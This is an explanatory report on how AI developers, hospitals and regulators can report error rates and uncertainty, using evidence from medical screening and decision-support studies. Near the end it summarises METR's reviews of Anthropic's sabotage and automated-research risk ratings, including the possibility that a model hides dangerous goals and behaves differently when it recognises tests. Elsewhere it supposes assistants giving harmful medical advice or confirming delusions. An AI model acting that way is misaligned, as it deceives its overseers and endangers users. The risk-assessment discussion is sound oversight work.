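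Some laboratories also divide uncertain genetic variants into low, middle and high tiers. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these laboratories and found that no variant in the low tier later moved to "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic". However, the two laboratories that tracked every evaluation had examined most variants only once, which makes the finding a little less reassuring. One of the four generally leaves the low tier off its reports. An AI developer could likewise choose not to tell people about weak flags, but reviewers would first need to read a sample of those flags to confirm that few are real.

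### Results that arrive before an explanation

Since April 2021, US federal rules have generally barred health providers from delaying patients' access to electronic test results. Many patients now read their results online before a doctor has seen them.

Most patients seem to like receiving test results immediately, even before they hear from a doctor. In 2023, Bryan Steitz and colleagues published a survey of 8,139 patients and caregivers who had looked up test results through portals at four American medical centres. About 96% wanted to keep receiving results immediately, as did almost as large a share of those with abnormal results. However, about 17% of people with abnormal results said that reading them before hearing from a doctor had made them more worried, compared with 5% of those with normal results. Fewer than one in five of the people invited replied, and everyone in the survey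 had chosen to open their results, so it probably underrepresents people who dread portals.

These patients knew they had taken a test and could usually call the doctor who ordered it. A chatbot user has neither advantage. The survey therefore supports giving people quick access to results they are expecting, but it is weaker evidence about whether to send them unexpected ones. It also measured what people prefer, which may not be what helps them understand the results.

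### Alzheimer's risk: bad news with careful preparation

A common variant of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. Doctors long worried that telling healthy people they carried the variant would cause lasting distress, especially since nothing could prevent the disease. In a trial published in 2009, Robert Green and colleagues tested this on 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They randomly assigned participants to learn their APOE result or not, and followed them for a year.

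The two groups did not differ significantly in average anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, carriers of the risk variant felt more distress about it than non-carriers. People who had been more distressed before the trial also tended to be more distressed afterwards.

This is good evidence that people can cope with an uncertain and unwelcome result, but only under favourable conditions. The participants had volunteered, genetic counsellors prepared them and explained the result, and the researchers had excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. An unexpected message to someone who has spent a month discussing a conspiracy with a chatbot has none of these safeguards, and the researchers might have excluded that person from the trial.

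Measures of anxiety and depression can miss other effects. In a related study of the same programme, people who learned that they carried the variant were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who did not receive their result. In a separate 2014 study, Tara Lineweaver and colleagues found that older carriers who knew their result judged their memory more harshly, and did worse on a memory test, than carriers who did not know. A user who learns that an assistant "may have distorted your view of reality" could similarly begin to doubt sound judgements.

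### Where medicine is a poor guide

The most important difference is that many AI flags have no confirming test. Nearly all the women who came to the Chinese hospital with a positive blood test then had a procedure that examined the fetus's chromosomes directly. A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can confirm that it fits the definition of "severe distortion potential", but not that the user came to believe something false. The user may be the only person who knows that, and it is hard to notice that you have been misled. A wrong date or drug dose is much easier to confirm, because anyone can look up the right one.

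Repeated screening produces more false alarms. A woman usually has prenatal screening once per pregnancy, but a detector may examine every conversation a user has. With a specificity of 99%, someone who has 300 harmless conversations a year would receive about three false flags. If an independent second check with the same specificity had to confirm each flag, the chance of receiving even one in a year would be about 3%.

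Patients also usually agree to a test beforehand, while a user may first learn from the notice that a program has been examining their conversations. Someone who already believes they are under surveillance could take the notice as proof. This is a particular danger with flags for delusions, because an automatic message may do the most harm to the people who most need help.

Finally, the developer made the assistant that misled the user, whereas a laboratory does not cause the chromosome disorder it reports. The developer may therefore be tempted to set the threshold for notification so high that few people ever hear of a problem. Outsiders should be able to see the threshold and the reasons for it.

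The procedures that confirm a prenatal result carry a small risk of miscarriage, but checking a deadline or a dose is quick and harmless. A developer can therefore justify notifying people at a lower predictive value when it asks them only to make a check of this kind.

### Whether to notify, and when

The case for telling people early is strongest when they may soon act. Someone an assistant has persuaded to stop taking a medicine needs to know today, before a careful review could finish. People also tolerate many false alarms when the stakes are high. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey of 1,018 European women in which over 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. If both figures refer to all women screened, about seven in eight alarms would be false. In *Patient experience with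 non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)*, a Dutch study, 76% of people with a positive result were still glad to have taken the test, although five of the seven who regretted it had received a false alarm.

However, false alarms can have lasting effects. Two European studies in the review of women's preferences found more psychological harm three years after a false-positive mammogram than after a negative one, though an American study found that the added anxiety had gone within a year. People may also stop paying attention. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, an analysis of over 3.5 million American screenings found that 77% of women returned after a correct negative result, compared with 61–67% after a false positive and 56% after two in a row. Other data showed a decline of only about 3%, so the effect probably varies with the screening programme. Users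 can ignore or switch off AI notices much more easily than they can skip an appointment, and if they do, they will miss real warnings too.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Notifying someone does more good than harm on average if:

predictive value > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alarm)

At a predictive value of 6.5%, a correct notice would have to do over 14 times as much good as a false one does harm. At 86%, the good would have to be only about a sixth of the harm. The formula leaves out the attention each false alarm uses up, so the required ratios should be somewhat higher.

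Nobody has established the right threshold by experiment. A reasonable starting point would be to send an unrequested notice only when at least half of such flags are real. The developer could go lower if the user may be in physical danger and the suggested check is harmless. If the user has asked, the developer should answer whatever the predictive value. For our imaginary detector, the one-half threshold rules out sending unrequested notices after one check.

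Confirming a flag is often quicker than confirming a medical test result. A pregnant woman may wait six weeks between a blood test and the procedure that confirms it, but a second automated check takes seconds. Human review takes longer and may require the user's permission, so the developer has to decide whether to write to people before it. *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015), a Danish study, offers some reassurance about delay. It followed 272 women with false-positive mammograms and found no significant difference in later distress between those who got the all-clear at once and those who waited, some for over four months. All of them already knew about the alarming result, though, so the study cannot show how they would have felt if nobody had told them until the result was certain.

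For most flags, the developer should complete every automated check before notifying the user, then use the notice to ask permission for someone to read the conversation. If the matter is urgent, the developer should send the notice at once and describe the flag as unconfirmed. If the flag concerns a possible delusion, the developer should involve mental health professionals in designing the response instead of sending a standard message.

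### A sample notice and a correction

In this example, two automated checks flagged a conversation about medicine. The figures are invented.

> **Please check something from your conversation on 3 March.** The assistant may have told you that a herbal supplement can replace your blood pressure tablets. We know of no good evidence for this. Please don't stop or change your tablets because of that conversation without first asking a pharmacist or doctor. If you have already stopped, please contact one of them today. Two automated checks flagged your conversation, but nobody has read it, and the checks are sometimes wrong. When people reviewed 200 conversations that both checks had flagged for medical advice, they found a real problem in 160. You have done nothing wrong, and this does not affect your account. You can reread the conversation, ask for a person to review it, or turn off these notices.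 If we find that the flag was a mistake, we will tell you.

The notice identifies the doubtful claim, because "your conversation may have contained inaccurate information" would leave the user to guess which part to worry about. It has no severity label. The advice comes before the statistics and is sound even if the flag is wrong. It directs the user to a pharmacist rather than back to the assistant, which might repeat the error. The alert on a locked phone should show only that a message has arrived, since other people may see the screen. The notice's wording, like that of the other samples, needs testing.

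The promise to correct mistakes is worth making only if the developer can keep it. Chen and colleagues studied the records of a laboratory that had reclassified 7.3% of its uncertain genetic variants. About 80% of those turned out to be benign or probably benign, after an average of 31 months. Patients do not always find out about such changes. Only 21.4% of the health professionals surveyed in *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing* said they would contact a patient whose variant had changed category many years after the test.

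Patients seem to want that contact. For *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people whose variants had been reclassified. The patients generally wanted to hear about any change, even from "uncertain" to "benign", and often took the news as a sign that someone was still looking after them. All 20 had received such an update, so the sample may be missing people who would rather have been left alone.

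An AI developer should therefore record which users it has notified and which version of the detector produced each flag. If a reviewer overturns a flag, or a better detector shows that a whole batch was wrong, it can then reach everyone affected. It should do so within days, through the same channel as the original notice:

> **Correction to our message of 4 March**
>
> We told you that the assistant may have advised you to replace your blood pressure tablets with a supplement. With your permission, a person has now read the conversation. The assistant had told you to keep taking the tablets, and our automated checks were wrong. If you changed anything because of our message, please talk to your pharmacist or doctor. We are sorry for the worry we caused.

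## Reporting to clinicians

Hospitals use AI to warn that a patient may be getting worse, to read scans and to summarize medical records. Suppose an alert on a ward computer warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. "This model is 90% accurate" gives the doctor little to act on. A useful report on the tool would answer more specific questions:

- What task did the testers set, and on which patients? A tool that predicts sepsis well in an emergency department may do worse on a maternity ward.
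- How often does the tool make the error that matters most? A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy is far more dangerous than one that leaves out an old ankle sprain, and an average over all omissions hides the difference.
- How often is the tool right among patients like those in this hospital?
- Does it work equally well for different groups of patients?
- What should the clinician do when the tool is doubtful, for example when its confidence score is low or some of the patient's measurements are missing?

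Many clinicians can't work out the chance that a patient is ill from the tool's sensitivity and specificity, even though they learn about both in training. A developer who publishes only those figures may therefore leave the third question unanswered.

### How clinicians read test accuracy

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Participants read about four patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table compares their median estimates with the ranges that an expert panel took from published research.

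| Possible disease | Before the test: estimate | Before the test: evidence | After a positive result: estimate | After a positive result: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Participants also answered a question about an imaginary test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Their median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result had the disease was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every person with the disease. Many participants may have repeated the specificity.

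About half of the participants were still in training, but senior doctors made similar mistakes. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul also overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios.

These surveys may exaggerate how badly clinicians reason at work, where they rarely have to give a probability as a number. But the errors could affect treatment. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 78% of participants said they would treat the heart patient after a positive stress test, although the true probability of disease was at most 11%.

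The most useful result for anyone reporting on an AI tool is why participants made errors. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the test's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. Morgan and colleagues worked out the ratio each participant had implicitly used. For the urine test, the median was 9, which is what the evidence supports. Participants went wrong mainly because they started from a 20% probability of disease instead of at most 1%. Starting from 1%, the same ratio would have given them about 8%.

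Participants overestimated the starting probability in every scenario, and for the stress test they also overestimated the strength of the result. A report that gives only sensitivity and specificity does not correct an overestimated starting probability.

### One alert in two hospitals

The table shows results for a hypothetical alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It covers 1,000 patients in a hospital where 10% have the condition and 1,000 in a hospital where 2% do.

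| Out of 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Patients with the condition but no alert | 20 | 4 |

In the first hospital, about one alert in two is correct. In the second, the same software produces six false alerts for every correct one. Staff there may soon stop responding to alerts. A developer that quotes 47% to both hospitals would mislead the second.

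A 14% chance of sepsis justifies examining the patient at once, but it is a weak reason to start strong antibiotics without further assessment.

This calculation is only a first approximation, because sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals. A tool tested on severely ill patients may miss more cases at a hospital where most patients are in the early stages of the disease. The hospital should review a sample of its own alerts. If 14 of 100 are correct, the 95% interval is about 9% to 22%, which is narrow enough to show that the 47% from the other hospital doesn't apply.

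A doctor may know that a patient is at higher risk than the hospital average, for instance because of a high fever, and can adjust for that. But if the tool has already used the patient's temperature, the doctor would be counting the fever twice, so the report should list the tool's inputs.

For the second hospital, a message beside the alert might read:

> **About 1 in 7 of these alerts is correct in this hospital.** We reviewed 100 alerts from January to March, and 14 of the patients had sepsis. Examine the patient now and follow the sepsis protocol. Do not start antibiotics because of the alert alone. In the developer's test, the tool missed 1 in 5 patients with sepsis, so the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis. Nobody has tested the tool on pregnant patients.

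### Confidence scores

The hospital's figure of 1 in 7 is an average over all alerts. A developer can also display a confidence score for each output, but experiments on medical staff show some of the same problems as experiments on general users.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then received suggestions from an AI that was right about 81% of the time. Each stage added more information: a probability for each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, then areas of high and low confidence.

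High confidence scores increased clinicians' trust but made them rely on the AI too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. Low scores made them agree with the AI less often and take longer. Slowing down is a sensible response to a doubtful suggestion, so the low scores probably worked as intended. But the sample was small, and everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons between stages.

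The 2025 review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* describes another study with a similar pattern. Showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI was highly certain. High certainty scores therefore need at least as much checking as low ones.

Some studies measure success in ways that could hide this problem. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians assessed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose more, from 2.8 to 3.7. These measures don't show whether physicians saved time by going straight to the doubtful areas or by looking less carefully at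 the rest.

More information doesn't necessarily change clinicians' opinions of an AI tool. In the 2026 experiment *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, the amount of information physicians received with an AI recommendation had no detectable effect on their confidence in the tool or on how effective they thought it was.

### Explanations and biased models

Developers often add an explanation of why the AI reached its conclusion, hoping that clinicians will notice when the reasoning is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

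Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

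Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. The table shows how far each kind of AI advice changed that figure.

| AI advice | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 percentage points | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage from the biased models by about 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from 3 points worse to 7 points better, so they may have helped, made no difference or done harm. Even a 7-point improvement would have made up for only about two-thirds of the damage.

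Explanations may add little even when the model is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

A biased model is hard to recognize from one patient at a time. A high probability of pneumonia looks reasonable for an 84-year-old who is short of breath. The bias becomes obvious only when someone compares the model's errors in hundreds of older patients with its errors in younger ones. Clinicians on a ward can't make that comparison while seeing patients, so whoever tests the tool has to make it and report the results.

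### When results differ between patient groups

These comparisons often involve small numbers. Suppose a hospital tests an AI that drafts summaries of medical records. It checks the summaries of 440 patients with a recorded allergy. The AI leaves out an allergy for 12 of the 400 patients whose appointments were in English, and for 3 of the 40 who had an interpreter.

| Patients | Allergies omitted | Rate | 95% interval |
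|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment in English | 12 of 400 | 3% | about 2% to 5% |
| Appointment with an interpreter | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | about 3% to 20% |
| Everyone | 15 of 440 | 3.4% | about 2% to 6% |

The combined rate of 3.4% would be accurate but hide the possible problem, because English-speaking patients make up 91% of the sample. Saying "The AI is two and a half times as likely to omit an allergy for patients who need an interpreter" would treat three cases as proof. Saying "There was no significant difference between the groups" is also misleading, since many readers would take it to mean the tool works equally well for both.

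The best way to judge the difference between the two groups is to calculate an interval for it. Here the omission rate is 4.5 percentage points higher for patients with an interpreter, with a 95% interval from about 1 point lower to 17 points higher. If the AI were equally likely to make omissions for both groups, at least 3 of the 15 omissions would fall in the smaller group by chance about 15% of the time. Checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap is less reliable, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is well established.

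A report to the hospital's doctors could say:

> The AI's summaries left out a recorded allergy for 12 of 400 patients seen in English (3%) and for 3 of 40 patients seen with an interpreter (7.5%). We have checked too few patients with interpreters to know whether the summaries are worse for them. Their rate could be about the same or several times higher. We are checking 360 more of their records. Until we finish, clinicians should check every patient's original allergy list before prescribing.

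The last instruction covers every patient because even 3% is too high for an error that could kill someone, and opening the allergy list takes seconds. Telling doctors to check the list only for patients with interpreters would also suggest that the other summaries were safe.

The additional records would probably show whether the summaries are worse for patients with interpreters. If the rates stayed the same with 400 patients in each group, the interval for the difference would shrink to about 1 to 8 percentage points, and the hospital could say with reasonable confidence that they are worse. It would still have to find out why. For example, patients with interpreters may have longer records, in which case the AI may also omit more allergies for English speakers with long records.

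A report should also state how many groups the team compared. If a team compares 20 unrelated pairs of groups and no pair really differs, there is about a 64% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. The rule for zero counts also applies to each group, so if a group of 40 patients has no omissions, its true omission rate could still be as high as about 7%.

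### Model Facts and other labels

A message beside an alert has room for very little of this. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed putting the rest on a one-page "Model Facts" label, like the information on a medicine packet. It describes what the model predicts and for whom, where its training data came from, how it performed in each test, how to use it and when not to. The example label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. It also states how common sepsis was among the patients tested, which helps a hospital judge whether the published predictive value applies to its own patients.

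American health-record software has had to provide similar information under a federal rule, HTI-1. HHS (2023), the US health department, said the rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information about the algorithms they rely on. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available since January 2025. They include who paid for the tool, its intended patients and known risks, how its developers validated it and how well it performs.

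This requirement is about to end. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs certification, issued a new rule called HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule removes 14. The requirements the rule drops include the model information and the rules on managing the tools' risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, says those risk rules covered continued monitoring for changes in performance. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirement was still formally in force in early December.

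ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC's proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

The first argument is plausible, since most people in the experiments on probability words also ignored definitions that were one click away. But it is mainly a reason not to expect a busy clinician to read 31 items. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some mentioned other readers, namely the hospital committees that choose AI tools and check their safety. These committees have time to read the details and can decide what clinicians see. From 28 December, a hospital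 that wants the information will have to ask for it, preferably in the purchase contract and again with each update.

The FDA will fill only part of the gap. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that labelling describe a model's inputs and outputs, training and test data, performance and known limitations, and it includes an example model card. The guidance is not binding, and a hospital should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. Many of the tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review. US law exempts some software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that clinicians' review will catch a biased model, but their experiment didn't test the exemption directly, because it used medical images and the exemption doesn't cover software that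 analyses them.

None of the experiments cited here tested what clinicians understood after reading a Model Facts label, the 31 source attributes or the FDA's example card. The closest is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), in which one group saw an AI tool's performance figures beside its advice. According to the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), this group's average trust was 4.65, compared with 4.95 among clinicians who used a familiar scoring system instead. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment can't show whether performance figures help clinicians reject bad advice. This lack of evidence weakens the case for requiring any particular label, but it doesn't show that hospitals can do without the information.

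A hospital can also learn from its own records by logging how often staff override a tool and why. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, is running a test in six states of AI that reviews requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic describes records from Texas in which the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove the AI was wrong, because a cautious system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of the reversed cases. Similarly, if doctors on a ward dismiss most sepsis alerts, the log shows how often they disagree with the tool, but someone would have to review what happened to the patients to learn how often the doctors were right.

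## Reporting to regulators

Regulators usually have to rely on what companies send them, whereas a hospital can check an AI tool against its own patients' records. One regulatory decision may also affect several companies and millions of users. Regulators therefore need findings they can compare across companies and trace back to the evidence. They also need to know what result would justify stepping in.

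Companies' rates are easy to misread when one counts conversations and another counts users. Suppose one company reports that its assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 8 of every 10,000 conversations, and another reports that this happens to 30 of every 10,000 users each week. If those users each have ten conversations a week and nobody gets dangerous advice twice, the second company's rate is 3 in 10,000 conversations. That is less than half the first company's rate, although the reported figure looks almost four times as bad.

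Results from different detectors are harder to reconcile than results in different units. A regulator could ask both companies to run their detectors on the same conversations, or have one outside body assess every company. METR took the second approach for another kind of risk, misalignment in the AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. METR also states in the report whether the companies' redactions removed anything important to its conclusions.

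To trace a figure such as "8 in 10,000", an official needs the sample, the detector's version, the results of any checks on the detector and the name of someone who can answer questions. Without these, an official who doubts the figure can only accept or reject it.

A rate alone doesn't determine whether a regulator should act. If a regulator has decided to act above 10 in 10,000, and the estimate is 8 with a range of 3 to 15, the estimate is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it. It's then unclear whether to act, unless the regulator has said beforehand which of the two it will use.

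### Do numbers make officials overconfident?

Government experts often avoid numbers on purpose. They worry that officials will mistake a subjective guess of 65% for a measurement and take risks because of it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2007 US intelligence report whose writers feared that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

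Vague words can also mislead. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe how the American Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan for the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. Among themselves they put its chance of success at about 30%, but in their written report to President Kennedy they said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

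Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the worry about numbers on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read scenarios, such as a plan to rescue hostages in Syria, that gave probabilities either in words or as percentages. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

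Percentages generally made people more cautious than words did. Among online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, support for acting was 4.5 with percentages and 5.3 with words, while support for waiting was 4.1 with percentages and 3.1 with words. Among another 208 officials, who read several scenarios, support for acting was only 0.1 points lower with percentages, a difference that could be due to chance.

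These results are good evidence against the fear that giving officials numbers leads them to take risky action, but they don't show that numbers improve decisions. Part of the effect may come from how the researchers matched words to numbers. They replaced "likely" with 65% and "unlikely" with 35%, but a 1990 review they cite, by Mosteller and Youtz, found that people typically read these words as 69% and 16%. In the hostage scenario, it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians. People who read the words may therefore have imagined a safer and slightly more promising mission than the percentages described.

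The second experiment asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Here, using numbers made people somewhat less accurate. Officials who answered in percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and online participants had scores 11% worse. Percentages also led people to give more extreme answers, with officials' estimates averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those using phrases. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap in error scores to between 4% and 8%. The gap came mostly from the weakest estimators, and the better half of participants did about equally well with either format.

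False precision is therefore a bigger danger for the people who write estimates than for those who read them. An employee who has to put a number on a judgement may write 95% when it would have been more accurate to say "very likely", which starts at 80% on the American intelligence scale. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. A regulator can also ask for a range instead of a single figure.

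Mandel and Irwin found that numerical ranges conveyed probabilities better than words did. Their participants were members of the public, but officials and online participants generally responded alike in experiments by Friedman and colleagues, so the result probably holds for regulators too. Mandel and Irwin also point out that even accountants habitually express probabilities in words, so a regulator who wants numbers will probably have to ask for them. If a form has to use words, the choice of words matters, because people understood evidence-based word lists better than the ones used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence bodies (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017, *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*).

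### What METR's reviews add to Anthropic's ratings

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated four catastrophic risks in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". METR reviewed the arguments behind two of these ratings, both for Claude Opus 4.6. One rating covered the risk that the model would sabotage an organization's work. The other covered automated research, where a model speeds up science or AI development so much that it leads to a catastrophe.

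METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate report on Opus 4.6, which had the same sabotage rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report itself.

| | Sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Did METR agree? | Yes | Yes |
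| METR's view of the argument | Several supporting claims were weak | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
| What else METR relied on | Weeks of public use without major incidents | Its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field |

A regulator who saw only the ratings would be slightly more reassured about automated research than about sabotage, even though Anthropic's case for automated research was weaker.

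The automated research rating rested mainly on a survey in which 16 Anthropic employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If every employee had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

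Five of the 16 had at first given higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their views. METR thought this could bias the result towards low risk. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

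In the sabotage review, METR agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, partly because models can recognize artificial tests and may behave differently in them. A regulator needs to see both judgements because a clean result is reassuring only if the test would have caught the problem.

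METR's reliance on public use matters most when a regulator is deciding whether to allow the release of a new model, because there is no record of that model in use. The regulator can't assume that the next assessment of "very low" is as well supported. A few weeks of public use without a serious incident are also better evidence of what a model can't do than of how likely a rare catastrophe is. METR noted that its conclusion on automated research did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

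METR also criticized Anthropic for not saying how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion on sabotage. If Anthropic had specified this in February, outsiders could have checked its reasons for changing that conclusion from "very low" to "low" in August.

Even METR's categories leave some of this out. METR recorded "significant issues" with the reasoning behind both ratings, meaning problems that don't change the main conclusion. Readers learn only from the written explanation that, without outside evidence, METR would probably have called some of the problems with automated research "critical".

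Outside review seems to have improved the sabotage report. After Anthropic revised it, METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review, and its check before publication led METR to reword one minor point. METR says it wants to move away from general veto rights. Auditors should send their findings directly to the regulator, including any that the company wants to keep from the public.

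### What current rules ask companies to say

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply.

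The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers express a risk in words or numbers, so a rating such as "moderate" is acceptable. But it asks them to include safety margins that allow for uncertainty and to describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. METR found that Anthropic's sabotage report lacked a similar description.

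California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that reports on new models must summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. Plural Policy's bill summary says developers can submit these confidentially, so the public may never see them.

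None of these duties clearly requires companies to give a probability or state separately how certain they are. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to admit when their evidence is weak.

Differing definitions also make the ratings hard to compare. Under SB 53, a catastrophe can be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's February report concerns far larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and says the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. An official therefore can't treat the report's "very low" rating as the chance of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

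In the United States, six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in the Jerusalem Post in December 2026, reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify how auditors should express uncertainty or whether their findings will be public. METR's reviews suggest that auditors should at least give separate opinions on the conclusion and on the evidence for it.

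Findings about everyday behaviour fit these rules poorly. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and the White House controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The European code covers harmful manipulation, but mainly as a strategic effort to influence large populations or powerful people. A company that learns its assistant sometimes confirms users' delusions may have no clear duty under any of these rules to report how often this happens.

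A common form would still be practical. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) already draws on both the European code and SB 53, so a company does not have to start from scratch for each regulator.

### A one-page report

The table shows a possible one-page report. The company, the figures and the regulator's threshold are invented, and nobody has tested the form on officials.

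| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | In October 2026, Assistant A (version 3.1) told some users to stop or change a prescribed medicine without first asking a doctor or pharmacist. |
| **Likelihood** | About 12 in 10,000 conversations about medicines (range 9 to 28). |
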